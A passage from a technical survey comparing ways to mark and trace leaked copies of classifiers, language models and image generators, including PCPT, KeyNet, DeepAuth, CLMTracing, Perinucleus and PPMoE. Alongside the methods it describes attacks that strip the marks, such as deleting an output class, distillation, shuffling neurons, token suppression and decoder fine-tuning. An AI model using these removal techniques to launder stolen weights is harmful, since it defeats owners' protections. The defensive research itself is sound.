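The comparison isn't quite fair, because Greenblatt and colleagues hid general skills. An example of good code can bring back the skill of writing code, but knowing one invented person's salary doesn't help anyone work out another's. Running the same attack on the Spanish or instruction-following model would better test whether rearranging the weights is stronger than a password. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they have no cryptographic proof of security, that their models are small, and that the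 sizes of the weights partly reveal which ones the key moves.

The method has the same limitation as the others for tracing leaks. It can nest several keys so that each higher level of access includes the lower ones, but everyone at one level makes the same swaps and ends up with the same weights. If one of them posted the unlocked model, nothing in it would identify that person.

### Queries, encoders and weights

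If each user's encoder has its own fixed string, the string in an SSAT query to a hosted service is fairly good evidence of whose encoder made the key. The evidence is much weaker with ActiveDaemon's shared encoder, unless the server also checks the user's account.

Neither scheme identifies the source of leaked weights, because every user's keys work on the leaked copy. If the customer who leaked them also leaks an SSAT encoder with a fixed string, the owner can run any picture through it, decode the string and identify whose encoder it was. A careful thief would keep the encoder private and could offer the stolen model as a paid service, adding the keys to customers' plain images before the model processes them. The owner could query this service and see correct answers, but would never see a keyed image. A thief who has retrained the model to work without keys doesn't need the encoder.

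To trace the weights themselves, the owner has to make the copies different. Serial-number models, which Ren and colleagues mention among earlier schemes, do this by training a string into a customer's copy.

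## Giving each customer a different copy of a classifier

The owner can trace a leaked copy only if the customers' copies differ, since identical copies give identical test results. The owner can train each copy to respond differently to a few inputs that only the owner knows, then identify a leaked copy by querying it with those inputs. Alternatively, the owner can arrange the weights differently in each copy without changing any of its answers. This takes almost no work, but the owner can then identify a leaked copy only by reading its file.

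### PCPT: a set of video frames for each customer

In Fan and colleagues' method, PCPT (passive copyright protection and traceability), a model's owner fine-tunes the original classifier separately for each customer, such as Alice and Bob. The owner shoots a video unrelated to the model's task, keeps it secret, and picks 100 frames for Alice and 100 different ones for Bob. The owner then trains each copy for 50 epochs to put its customer's frames in an additional class, which is an eleventh class if the task has ten. To check a suspicious service, the owner submits both sets of frames and counts how many of each set land in that class.

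Neighbouring frames look alike, which makes each set easier to learn. The marking lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6% on average.

To prepare for a dispute over ownership, the owner can also compute perceptual hashes of some frames and of an image that identifies the owner, combine them by XOR and store the results on a blockchain. Anyone can combine any two pictures this way, so the useful evidence is the date of the record. This step does not help trace a copy to a customer.

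### The rule for naming a customer

Let T_Alice and T_Bob be the shares of Alice's and Bob's frames that the suspect model puts in the extra class. The owner names Alice if

T_Alice > 85%, T_Bob < 60%, and T_Alice − T_Bob ≥ 40 points

and names Bob if the same holds with the two reversed. Otherwise the owner names nobody. Fan and colleagues tested one digit classifier, LeNet-5, and four CIFAR-10 classifiers, each in an Alice version and a Bob version:

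| Network | Alice's copy: her frames | Alice's copy: Bob's frames | Bob's copy: his frames | Bob's copy: Alice's frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | 99% | 48% | 100% | 11% |
| GoogLeNet | 98% | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet18 | 100% | 4% | 100% | 2% |
| DenseNet121 | 100% | 34% | 95% | 6% |

The rule gives the right answer for all ten copies. The closest case is Alice's VGG-16 copy. Its 99% is above 85%, its 48% is below 60%, and the gap is 51 points, so the owner names Alice.

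With 100 frames per customer, the 60% limit changes the outcome only when the scores are exactly 100% and 60%, because a gap of 40 points already keeps the lower score at 60% or less.

Alice's VGG-16 copy put nearly half of Bob's frames in the extra class although it had never trained on them. It had probably learned what frames from this video look like in general. Its training data included none of Bob's frames with a different label, so it didn't learn to be more selective. The same lack of selectivity would explain why look-alike pictures triggered the extra class in 13 of 40 attempts in the forgery test. Overlap between customers' sets is a serious problem for tracing. Forged pictures matter less because the owner chooses which pictures to submit.

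This overlap matters more as the number of customers grows, and Fan and colleagues tested only two. With a hundred customers, each leaked copy would be tested against 99 wrong sets of frames. If 1% of wrong sets scored above 60%, and the results were independent, about 63% of leaked copies would have at least one wrong set above 60%. The ten measurements in the table are far too few to rule out a rate of 1%. In most cases where a wrong set scored that high, the owner would name nobody rather than an innocent customer, because the leaker's own frames would still score close to 100%. An owner could reduce the overlap by using a different video for each customer, or by training each copy to reject other customers' frames.

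### PCPT after fine-tuning and pruning

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the marked copies for up to 200 epochs on half of the test images. The largest drop was in Alice's DenseNet121 copy. The share of her frames that worked fell from 100% to 89% after 50 epochs, four points above the threshold, and later recovered to 95%. The response of Alice's VGG-16 copy to Bob's frames was much less stable. It was 1%, 26%, 1% and 16% after 50, 100, 150 and 200 epochs.

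In the results for Bob's DenseNet121 copy after fine-tuning, the columns for Alice's and Bob's frames are almost certainly swapped. As printed, the copy recognised about 90% of Alice's frames and 8% of Bob's, which would lead the owner to name Alice as the source of a leak. Before fine-tuning, it recognised 6% of Alice's frames and 95% of Bob's.

The rule still worked after pruning removed about 80% of the weights in LeNet-5, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, and about 50% in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Fan and colleagues argue that a thief would not prune more than 50% of the weights, because accuracy then falls sharply.

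They did not test deleting the eleventh output, which would prevent the rule from identifying anyone. The same simple attack threatens Sun and colleagues' ownership test.

### KeyNet: a signature that only one customer's copy recognises

*KeyNet* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2021) trains each copy to ignore signatures other than its own. The owner starts with pictures unrelated to the task, such as handwritten digits for a clothing classifier. To make the signature, the owner joins the customer's details to its own, hashes the result with SHA-256 and turns 25 characters of the digest into a small square of grey pixels. The owner then stamps this square on the pictures, either in one of the four corners or in the centre.

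The owner then trains the classifier together with a small secret network of only 400 to 500 weights. The secret network takes the classifier's scores for a stamped picture and predicts where the stamp is, so the classifier learns to encode the position in its scores. The training data also include unstamped pictures, pictures with fake signatures, and other kinds of pictures with the genuine signature. For all of these, the correct answer is "no signature".

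To test tracing, Jebreel and colleagues took a classifier for five kinds of clothing and fine-tuned a copy for each of two users, for 30 epochs each. They queried each copy with stamped pictures for both users, and they suggest using about six pictures per user. The secret network for the right user found the position almost every time, while the other user's network detected no signature. This separated the users much more cleanly than PCPT did on VGG-16, but the test covered only two users and an easy task.

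KeyNet's secret network also needs the suspect service's scores for all the classes, which a thief can stop returning, whereas PCPT needs only the predicted class.

Jebreel and colleagues had no false claims in their eight tests of KeyNet on unmarked models. They claim a model only if the secret network, when connected to it, gives the right position at least 90% of the time, and accuracy never exceeded 20% in these tests. Blind guessing among the six possible positions would be right about 17% of the time. Fan and colleagues misread KeyNet's accuracies on unmarked VGG-16 and ResNet18 models, 7.92% and 18.92%, as false-positive rates, and present PCPT as an improvement because its false-positive rate is zero.

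PCPT's figure for an unmarked model is necessarily zero, because that model lacks the extra class. Testing against another customer's copy is more useful for tracing, and PCPT's highest figure there was 48%.

KeyNet's mark survived ordinary fine-tuning, with the secret network still right between 94.7% and 99.1% of the time after up to 200 epochs on 30% of the training data. But an attacker who knew the method could overwrite the mark by training in a new one. On the LeNet clothing classifier, an attacker with 10% of the training data reduced the owner's detection accuracy from nearly 100% to 57.4%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 89.9% to 88.9%. Jebreel and colleagues write that overwriting the mark with 10% of the data or less causes a substantial loss of accuracy, but this holds for only some of their models. A score of 57.4% is too low for a claim of ownership under the 90% rule.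 It might still help with tracing if every other customer's score were close to 17%, but nobody has tested this.

### Making many copies cheaply

Wang and colleagues also give each buyer's copy its own triggers. According to a survey by Xue and colleagues, the owner adds wrongly labelled images to the training data so that each copy responds to its own set of trigger images. Xue and colleagues say this method can produce many copies but do not give a number. If the wrong labels are ordinary classes, the classifier has no extra output for a thief to delete.

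In *DeepAuth* (2022), Lao, Zhao and colleagues made 1,024 differently marked copies of a digit classifier and another 1,024 of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The owner starts with images close to the border between two classes, such as a picture of a cat altered until the model only just classifies it as a dog. For each copy, the owner chooses ten such images and fine-tunes the model until it gives them their original labels again. The copy's answers to these ten images are its signature. The owner also trains on a slightly less altered and a slightly more altered version of each image, with the labels the model already gives them, so that the border moves only a little.

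Making each copy takes very little compute because the owner fine-tunes on only about 30 images. At least 99.8% of the chosen images changed class as intended. On CIFAR-10, 2.1% to 2.4% of the copies' ordinary predictions also changed, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 1.6 points.

The copies should also be easy to tell apart. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 3% of the border images that the owner had not chosen for a copy changed class. If such changes were independent, the chance that a copy would accidentally match ten changes meant for another would be below 0.03^10, or about 6 in 10^16. Lao and colleagues did not report testing this directly by taking one of the 1,024 copies and identifying whose it was.

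The signatures break easily, which is a drawback for tracing. Lao and colleagues designed them to disappear when somebody alters the weights, so that any tampering with a model can be detected. Fine-tuning only the last layer left no copy with a perfect signature, and on ImageNet the signature was gone after five epochs. Almost all pruned CIFAR-10 copies failed the check even when it allowed 30% of the answers to be wrong. DeepAuth could identify a customer who posts the file unchanged, but a customer who quantised it first, as somebody had done with the leaked Mistral model, might well erase the signature without meaning to.

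Copies that differ can also help trace attacks on other customers. *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation* (2023) considers a buyer who uses one copy to design adversarial images that fool other buyers' copies. In each copy, the owner adds a different component, called a tracer, alongside the original classifier, so that images designed on that copy have recognisable features. An investigator can then trace the attack to a copy using only the attack images. A buyer who can read the program could probably find the tracer and remove it.

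### Rearranging weights without changing the answers

An owner can also mark a copy without any training. In a typical network, each neuron in a hidden layer multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights and adds up the results. If the total is negative, the neuron outputs zero. The next layer multiplies the output by the neuron's outgoing weight.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The first neuron has incoming weights 2 and −1 and outgoing weight 4. The second has incoming weights 1 and 3 and outgoing weight 5. For the inputs 3 and 1, the first neuron gives 2·3 − 1·1 = 5 and the second gives 1·3 + 3·1 = 6, so the output is 4·5 + 5·6 = 50.

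The owner can change the order of the neurons, as long as each keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. It can also double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weight:

| Copy | First neuron: in → out | Second neuron: in → out | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, −1) → 4 | (1, 3) → 5 | 4·5 + 5·6 = 50 |
| Neurons swapped | (1, 3) → 5 | (2, −1) → 4 | 5·6 + 4·5 = 50 |
| First neuron rescaled | (4, −2) → 2 | (1, 3) → 5 | 2·10 + 5·6 = 50 |

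These changes don't affect the answer to any input, because the order of addition doesn't matter and doubling a neuron's total before replacing negatives with zero doubles its output. By contrast, El Feghali and colleagues' key moves parts of the network without compensating elsewhere, so it ruins an ordinary model.

Reordering and rescaling neurons can produce far more distinct copies than any owner needs. Seven neurons can be arranged in 5,040 orders, enough for 5,000 customers, and a layer of 512 neurons has more than 10^1,166 orders. Rescaling can store one bit per neuron, with a doubled neuron standing for 1 and an unchanged one for 0. Making each copy takes seconds and needs no data, because it only involves rewriting a file. The copies are as accurate as the original, apart from tiny rounding differences that can occur when numbers are added in a different order.

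To read the mark, the owner matches the neurons in the leaked file to those in the original and checks their order. Fine-tuning and pruning would probably leave most neurons recognisable, so the order should often survive. But the owner can't identify a copy by querying it, because every copy gives the same answers. If a thief offers the model as a service and keeps the file private, the owner can't trace the copy.

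A customer who suspects such a mark can remove it as easily as the owner added it, without knowing what it is or being sure it is there. If the customer shuffles the neurons at random, every order is equally likely whatever the owner's order was, so no trace of a mark in the order remains. To remove the scaling, the customer can rescale every neuron so that the squares of its incoming weights add up to 1. In the example, the incoming weights (2, −1) and (4, −2) both become about (0.894, −0.447), with an outgoing weight of about 8.94, so the original and the marked copy are identical again.

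The method is still worth considering as a second mark, because many leakers will post the file without shuffling anything and the owner loses almost nothing by adding it.

DeepMarks, Chen and colleagues' scheme, also marks the weights, but by retraining each copy, mainly to withstand customers who combine theirs.

### Serial numbers that unlock one copy

*Deep Serial Number* (Tang, Du and Hu, 2020) combines tracing with access control by making each copy work only with its own serial number. The number is a 3 × 3 square of black or white pixels, which the customer's software stamps on every image in a fixed position.

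The owner first trains an ordinary classifier, the teacher, and keeps it secret. For each customer, the owner then trains a new network, the student, to imitate the teacher's class scores, a process called distillation. Each batch contains 500 images stamped with the customer's number and 500 without it. On the stamped images, the student learns to match the teacher. On the plain images, the training reverses the usual adjustments to the student's early layers, which pushes the student to discard the information that separates the classes.

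The table gives the accuracy of the teacher and of the student with and without its number.

| Task | Teacher | Student with number | Student without number | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (10 classes) | 99.9% | 99.8% | 9.2% | 10% |
| Traffic signs (43) | 97.0% | 97.2% | 8.2% | 2.3% |
| Faces (83) | 87.9% | 87.3% | 7.3% | 1.2% |

Tang and colleagues describe the accuracy without the number as close to random guessing. That is true for the digits, but accuracy is more than three times the chance level for traffic signs and about six times for faces. Some of the excess may come from classes of unequal size.

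To trace a leaked copy, the owner would stamp each customer's number on some test images and see which number unlocks the model. This assumes that Alice's copy rejects Bob's number, which Tang and colleagues did not test. They only compared images with the right number to images with no number. Training did not include wrong numbers either, so it did not directly teach the student to reject a number that differs from its own by one pixel. They also report only one student per task, so they could not measure how well the numbers separate customers.

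Nine pixels also allow only 512 different numbers. A thief who knows where the stamp goes could try each number on ten labelled pictures, for a total of 5,120 queries, and keep the one that gives the most correct answers. Tang and colleagues suggest enlarging the pattern for high-resolution images, which would make guessing much harder only if the larger pattern had more squares rather than the same nine made bigger.

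If the thief sells access to the model, the service has to stamp the customers' images itself. It would put the same stamp on the owner's test images, covering any number the owner had put there. Every test image would then get a good answer, and the owner would learn nothing. The owner would need the model file to test the numbers.

Tang and colleagues tested attacks on the digit classifier only. The lock still worked after pruning of up to 40% of the weights, with accuracy at 98.4% when the number was supplied and 9.9% or less when it wasn't. Fine-tuning on plain images with correct labels removed the lock, and doing so with 10% of the training data raised accuracy without the number to 94.7%. Tang and colleagues argue that the thief gains nothing, since a new network trained on the same data reached 93.2%. But the stolen model was slightly better at all four amounts of data they tried.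 Digits are also so easy to classify that a thief has little reason to steal a model for them, and the advantage might be larger on a harder task.

Removing the lock probably also stops the owner from tracing a leaked copy, because once the model works on plain images, they can no longer identify the customer by checking which number makes it work.

### Cost, access and survival

Jebreel and colleagues trained their original models for 250 epochs, which on CIFAR-10 means processing 12.5 million images. A PCPT copy requires about 2% as much processing, a KeyNet copy at least 12%, and a DeepAuth copy about 0.02% or less. A serial-number copy requires a new training run. Making copies for a thousand customers would therefore take about as much processing as 20 full training runs with PCPT and at least 120 with KeyNet. The owner would also have to remake every copy after each major update to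 the model.

| Method | Copies tested | Work per copy | What the owner needs | After fine-tuning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCPT | 2 per network | 50 epochs on a tenth of the data | Predicted classes | At least 89% of frames work | Works with 50–80% of weights removed |
| KeyNet | 2 | 30 epochs on all the data | Class scores | At least 94.7% detection | Works while the model is useful |
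| DeepAuth | 1,024 per task | Fine-tuning on about 30 images | Predicted classes | Lost, by design | Mostly lost |
| Rearranged weights | None | Rewriting a file | The file | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Serial numbers | 1 per task | A new distillation | The file, if the thief adds the number | Probably lost with the lock | Lock works with 40% of weights removed |

PCPT best combines modest resource use with low access requirements, provided that the thief leaves the extra class alone. The number of queries needed to trace a copy grows with the number of customers. With a thousand customers, submitting every PCPT frame would take 100,000 queries, which the thief might notice, while KeyNet would need about 6,000. An owner using PCPT could start with a few frames per customer and send the rest only for customers who seem likely to be the source of the leak.

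Distillation would probably defeat all of these marks. A thief can run ordinary pictures through the stolen copy, record its outputs and train a new network to reproduce them. The new network is not trained on the video frames, the signatures or the border images, and its weights are unrelated to the owner's arrangement. Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge that somebody can make an unmarked copy from a model's predictions, but assume the attacker has too little data. Fan and colleagues, Lao and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues did not test this attack either.

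A customer could copy a serial-number model especially easily. The customer would stamp the valid number on a large collection of pictures, record the model's answers, and then train a new network on the unstamped pictures, using those answers as labels instead of labeling the pictures by hand. The new network would need no serial number and carry no trace of the customer.

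## Tracing copies of language and image generators

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of tens of thousands. It has no short list of classes to which the owner could add a spare one. But its answer can be a whole string, so the owner can train each customer's copy to answer the same secret prompt with a different string. One set of prompts then works for any number of customers, whereas Fan and colleagues' classifiers needed a separate set of test images for each customer.

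Cost is a bigger problem for generators than for classifiers. Retraining all of a language model's billions of weights for each customer is expensive and can damage the model. The most practical methods therefore change few weights, or train the marks once and combine them differently for each customer. People also publish what generators produce, so an owner may be able to trace a copy from its output alone.

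### CLMTracing: a secret prompt whose answer names the customer

*CLMTracing* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) marks language models that write computer code. The secret prompt is a meaningless string of uppercase letters, digits, lowercase letters, punctuation and spaces, in that order, followed by "MODELWATERMARK". The customer's copy learns to reply with a string such as "giwhabbfne". There are about 141 trillion strings of ten lowercase letters, so an unmarked model will practically never produce the right one by accident, and one correct reply is enough to identify the customer.

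The owner fine-tunes each copy on fewer than 100 examples:

- ten secret prompts, all with the customer's string as the answer
- 10 or 25 random strings that break the rule, paired with the model's original answers, so that it doesn't respond to just any gibberish
- 50 ordinary programming tasks, so that it doesn't forget its job

To limit the damage, Zhang and colleagues change only 300 to 450 weights per layer. They choose these by fine-tuning the model once on the marks and once on ordinary tasks, and recording how far each weight moves. If weight i moves by S_w(i) for the marks and by S_p(i) for the ordinary tasks, its score is

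S(i) = α / S_w(i) + β · S_p(i)

where α and β are constants. The weights with the lowest scores matter a lot to the mark and little to ordinary work. During the final training, the owner also adds noise to the model's internal numbers, so that the mark can withstand small changes later.

All ten prompts worked on each of three models with 1.3 to 7 billion weights. To measure harm, Zhang and colleagues calculated the share of programming problems a model solved within 1, 5, 10 and 25 attempts, then added up the drops in these four scores. For the model StarCoder2, the total drop was zero on one benchmark and 14.3 percentage points on another, an average of about 3.6 points per score. Fine-tuning all the weights instead gave total drops of 23.7 and 37.9 points.

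They then fine-tuned the marked models on two public programming datasets, one with 33,000 examples. Afterward, eight to ten of the ten prompts still worked, compared with five to ten when the weights had been chosen at random. Since one reply is enough, the owner could have traced every copy.

How many customers the method can support is less certain. Zhang and colleagues tested strings of 5, 10 and 15 letters but did not report making copies for many customers, although even five letters allow 11.9 million combinations. They also did not test quantisation or merging (blending the weights of two models), and they acknowledge that merging may weaken the mark.

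In the published procedure, all customers' copies respond to the same prompts, so an owner who reveals one in a dispute lets every other customer block it. An owner with ten prompts would soon run out if they had to prove several cases.

### Perinucleus: thousands of marks in one model

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) assumed that in the worst case a prompt becomes useless after a single test, so they looked for a way to fit many more marks into one model. The prompts are ordinary English, which a thief can't easily filter out, and the answers to them are plausible but unusual.

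To make an answer, the owner starts with the unmarked model's probabilities for the next token. Suppose the most likely tokens have probabilities of 50%, 20%, 15%, 5%, 4% and 3%. The owner skips the most likely tokens until their total reaches 80%, which here takes three, and picks at random from the next three. Training the model to prefer a token that had, say, a 4% probability requires a much smaller change than training it to produce a random word. Nasery and colleagues call this Perinucleus sampling, after the region just outside a cell's nucleus.

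They put 24,576 such marks into Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and its scores on a standard set of benchmarks fell only slightly. When the answers were random words, the model got noticeably worse after 256 marks.

After fine-tuning on a public set of instructions, 77% of the marks still worked when the owner had inserted 1,024, and over 60% when the owner had inserted 8,192. The owner can make the marks more durable by accepting more harm to the model's performance. To limit this harm, Nasery and colleagues repeatedly pulled the weights back towards their original values during training and mixed in ordinary text. Without these precautions, 97% of the 1,024 marks survived, but the benchmark score was 58.0 instead of 61.1.

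Merging weakened the marks gradually. In an equal blend with an unmarked model of the same family, 61% of the 1,024 marks still worked. When the marked model made up a fifth of the blend, about 10% did. Nasery and colleagues did not test quantisation.

A partly erased set of marks can still prove ownership if enough of them work. An unmarked model might give some of the unusual answers by itself, but the random choice among k tokens limits how often this should happen to 1 in k. If the owner tests M marks and requires m matches, with m above M/k, the chance of wrongly claiming an unrelated model is at most

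exp(−(2/M) · (m − M/k)²)

With k = 3, M = 100 and m = 61, the formula gives about 2 in 10 million. If only 10% of the marks work, it provides no assurance, because unrelated models could in theory match a third of the marks.

To tell customers apart, the owner puts each mark in each copy with probability p. A customer's score is the number of marks still working in the leaked copy that the owner also put in that customer's copy. With M marks, an intact leaked copy should give its own customer a score of about M·p and every other customer about M·p². Nasery and colleagues consider 2,048 copies with p = 0.243. If there are also 2,048 marks, the expected scores are 498 for the source and 121 for anyone else. If only a tenth of the marks survived, the scores would still be about 50 and 12. Once the owner knows that a model is stolen, finding the source may be easier than proving the theft was,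 because answers that any model might give raise all customers' scores about equally.

The owner still has to fine-tune every copy separately, and a thief who runs the model as a service can suppress the marks without retraining. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) describes an attack on a model with 16 Perinucleus marks. Blocking the model's most likely first token removed the marked word from the start of every answer, but the word often appeared later in the text. Suppressing the word for several more tokens defeated all the marks and reduced the model's usefulness by less than 5%.

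### PPMoE: assembling each copy from ready-made parts

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) presents PPMoE, a scheme that avoids training a new copy for each customer. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which many leading developers now use. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion weights for each token and runs on a single large graphics processor, so a company can run it on its own premises.

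The scheme works as follows:

1. The owner gives each customer a codeword of 16 symbols, each of which is 0, 1, 2 or 3. This allows about 4.3 billion codewords.
2. For each of the 16 positions, the owner chooses a secret trigger, such as "zephyrquartz", and assigns a rarely used expert to each of the four symbols.
3. The owner trains 64 adapters, one for each symbol in each position. An adapter is a compact set of changes that the owner can add to the model's weights. When a prompt begins with the right trigger, the adapter makes the router choose the expert that stands for its symbol.
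4. For each customer, the owner picks the 16 adapters that spell the codeword and adds them to the original weights:

W_customer = W + U(1, w₁) + U(2, w₂) + … + U(16, w₁₆)

Here W is the original weights, wᵢ is the symbol in position i, and U(i, wᵢ) is the adapter for that symbol in that position. Making a copy only requires adding the adapters for its symbols to W.

Adapters that work individually can interfere with one another when combined, so Liu and colleagues regularly trained random combinations together. In a test without this step, they fully recovered only 25 of 50 codewords.

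An owner who has the leaked file can enter the triggers and see which experts the router chooses. The owner can also subtract the original weights from the leaked ones and calculate which adapters account for the difference. Both methods identified every copy when there were up to 10,000 customers.

An owner who can only query the suspect model must infer the marks from its answers. The owner builds candidate copies from its own adapters and changes one symbol at a time, keeping whichever version best predicts what the suspect writes. With 128 text-only queries per copy, Liu and colleagues recovered 234 of 240 codewords completely. When the service also returned first-token probabilities, they used 256 queries and recovered 239.

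They reported no false positives, but this is weak evidence because the unmarked models they tested were the originals from which they had made the copies. Their test compares how well the original and the marked candidate explain the suspect's answers, and an original will explain its own answers best. Models from other companies would have been a harder test.

Across mathematics, programming, factual questions and reading comprehension, the marked copies kept 96.9% of the originals' accuracy, but some individual losses were larger. Moonlight's accuracy on programming tasks fell from 55.8% to 49.9%, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy on reading comprehension fell from 45.7% to 38.3%.

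The marks withstood quantisation well. With the marked weights stored at four bits each, queries still recovered at least 84% of the symbols. Comparing the weights recovered the whole codeword even at three bits, when some of the models no longer worked properly. An owner may not need every symbol, because if five of the 16 were unreadable and the owner had drawn the symbols evenly, the other eleven would still allow 4.2 million combinations, far more than the 10,000 customers in the tests.

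Removing experts was a more effective attack. When a thief deleted the quarter of them that ordinary text used least, the router revealed only 69% to 77% of the symbols, and the model's predictions hardly got worse. Comparing the weights still identified every copy, because the adapters are in a different part of the model.

At least 98% of the symbols survived a fine-tuning attack, but Liu and colleagues trained on only 600 examples (300 steps with two examples each), compared with 33,000 in one of Zhang and colleagues' tests. Liu and colleagues' main tests also did not include merging with an unrelated model.

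PPMoE depends on keeping the original weights secret, since a customer who had them could see exactly what the owner had changed, so it would not protect a model whose unmarked version is already public. For a model with many paying customers and an unreleased original, it is the most promising of these methods because it is the only one tested with thousands of copies.

### EverTracer and KinGuard: ownership without a name

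*EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) tests for memorised text instead of secret answers. The owner fine-tunes the model on 100 ordinary news texts. To check a suspect model, the owner replaces some words in each text with similar ones and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the original and altered versions. A model that has memorised a text assigns an unusually high probability to its exact wording. The owner also runs the comparison on a reference model trained on other news, to allow for phrases that would be probable under any model.

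The owner sets the threshold so that at most 5% of unfamiliar texts pass as memorised. On freshly marked models, 97% to 100% of the 100 texts passed. After fine-tuning on up to 52,000 examples, 15% to 98% passed, depending on the model and the texts, and after pruning, 13% to 72% passed. The mark was still detectable when the marked model made up a tenth of a merged model. The method needs the probabilities of individual tokens, which many services don't return.

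*KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the text a suspect model produces. The researchers trained models on more than 300 stories about two invented families. To test a suspect, the owner submits the first half of each story and measures how closely the reply resembles the real second half. The owner then repeats this with control stories that were not in the training data. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen training story gets a closer match than a randomly chosen control story, so 50% means no sign of the mark.

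Freshly marked models scored 100%, and merged ones stayed near 100%. After fine-tuning, scores ranged from 62% to 100%. The 62% score is not very convincing evidence of a mark, since an unmarked version of the same model scored 55%.

Both methods can show that a model is the owner's, but neither can identify which customer's copy was leaked, because every copy would have been trained on the same texts. The simplest change would be to train each customer's copy on different texts and test a suspect model against every customer's set. This would be slow, because with KinGuard and a thousand customers, the owner would have to submit about 300,000 half-stories to the suspect model.

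Tracing a copy to one customer would also require stronger evidence than proving ownership. Suppose fine-tuning has left 15 of a customer's 100 EverTracer texts detectable, as happened in the worst case. In a set the model was never trained on, about five texts should be flagged by chance. One innocent customer's set would reach 15 only about once in 7,000 tries, so a score of 15 is good evidence of ownership. But among 999 innocent customers, at least one would score 15 or more about one time in eight, assuming independent results.

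Different customers' stories could also be too similar. A copy trained on stories about Alice's invented family may also become better at continuing stories about Bob's, much as one of Fan and colleagues' classifiers responded to nearly half of another customer's video frames. To measure this, the owner would have to test marked copies on other customers' sets, which neither paper does.

A more efficient design would vary facts within the same stories. For example, a character might be a baker in one version and a nurse in another. Ten such facts with two versions each would distinguish 1,024 customers, and the owner could ask every suspect model the same questions. But the owner would have to score the individual facts, since the rest of the story would be the same for everyone. Single details also might not survive fine-tuning as well as whole stories do.

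### Images and text that carry the identity

Many image generators first produce a compressed description of a picture, which a network called the decoder turns into pixels. Every picture passes through the decoder, so an owner can mark all of a customer's output by changing only this part.

Fernandez and colleagues gave each copy of an image generator its own fingerprint in *The Stable Signature* (2023). They first trained a separate network to read 48 bits from an image, then fine-tuned the generator's decoder until every picture it produced contained the chosen bits. Fine-tuning each new copy took about a minute on one graphics processor. They could still identify more than 90% of pictures after cropping them to a tenth of their area, with fewer than one false positive in a million.

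*WOUAF* (2023), by Kim and colleagues, removed the need for separate training for each customer. They trained a network once to convert any 32-bit string into adjustments to the decoder's weights. The owner can then make a new customer's decoder by entering a new string, and 32 bits are enough for about 4.3 billion customers.

Edited pictures often have a few wrong bits, so the owner has to accept imperfect matches. If the bits read from an unmarked picture are like coin tosses, the picture will match at least 41 of a given customer's 48 bits about 3 times in 10 million. But with 10,000 customers, about one unmarked picture in 320 will match somebody. To bring the chance of such a false match below one in a million, the owner would have to require 45 matching bits, and would then miss more edited pictures.

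*Stable Signature is Unstable* (Hu et al., 2024) shows that a customer who has the decoder can fine-tune it to remove the mark while keeping the pictures' quality. If an unmarked decoder for the same model is public, the customer can use that instead. Someone who has only a picture can add noise to it and have another generator restore it, which tends to destroy faint marks. These marks are therefore useful mainly against customers who make no effort to evade them.

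Text has less room for hidden bits than a picture, but code has many interchangeable forms. In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, Choi, Gao and Duan (2026) put a 24-bit identifier, enough for 16.8 million users, into code. They vary how the code names its variables and choose between equivalent ways of writing an operation. Each bit appears in several places, so a majority vote can correct scattered changes. Because the owner adds the identifier after the model has written the code, the identifier can link a program to an account but not to stolen weights.

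*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes a model trained to favour certain word choices whenever it answers in one domain, such as French. A stolen copy still produces this mark, and the owner can test for it with any French question. The mark doesn't rely on a fixed phrase or a secret prompt that a thief could filter out. It identifies the model but not the customer whose copy leaked. To identify customers, an owner would have to train a different pattern into each copy, and would probably need more text to tell thousands of patterns apart.

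Marks of this kind may also carry over to models that a thief trains on the stolen model's answers. Nasery and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a model trained this way picked up the original's statistical watermark. A secret prompt is much less likely to carry over, because the thief would have to include it in the training data by chance.

### The file, the service or only the output

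If the thief posts the weights publicly, as the leaker of Mistral's model did, the owner can use any of these methods. For PPMoE, testing the weights gives the strongest evidence, because quantising the model or deleting experts barely affected that test. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes methods that compare statistics of two models' weights to see whether one came from the other. These methods usually need the weights file, and they identify the model but not the customer.

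If the thief offers the copy only as a service, the owner's ability to trace it depends on what the service returns and on how well the marks survived. The table compares the methods for language models.

| Method | Names a customer | Needed from a service | After fine-tuning | After quantisation | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLMTracing | Yes | Text from up to 10 queries | 50–100% of prompts work | Not reported | Not reported |
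| Perinucleus | Yes, with different marks per copy | Text from many queries | 77% of 1,024 marks work | Not reported | 61% work in an equal blend |
| PPMoE | Yes | Text from 128 queries | At least 98% of symbols, after a small attack | At least 84% of symbols at four bits | Not reported for unrelated models |
| EverTracer | No | Token probabilities | 15–98% of texts detected | Not reported | Detected with a tenth of the blend |
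| KinGuard | No | Text from about 300 queries | Scores of 62–100% | Not reported | Scores near 100% |

Sometimes the owner has neither the model file nor access to a service that runs it, for instance when a thief uses the model privately and publishes only pictures or articles. The owner then can't submit secret prompts, so only a mark that the copy adds to its ordinary output can identify the customer. A single picture can be enough if nobody has removed the mark, but a language model's word choices usually provide enough evidence only over a longer text.

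## Customers who combine their copies

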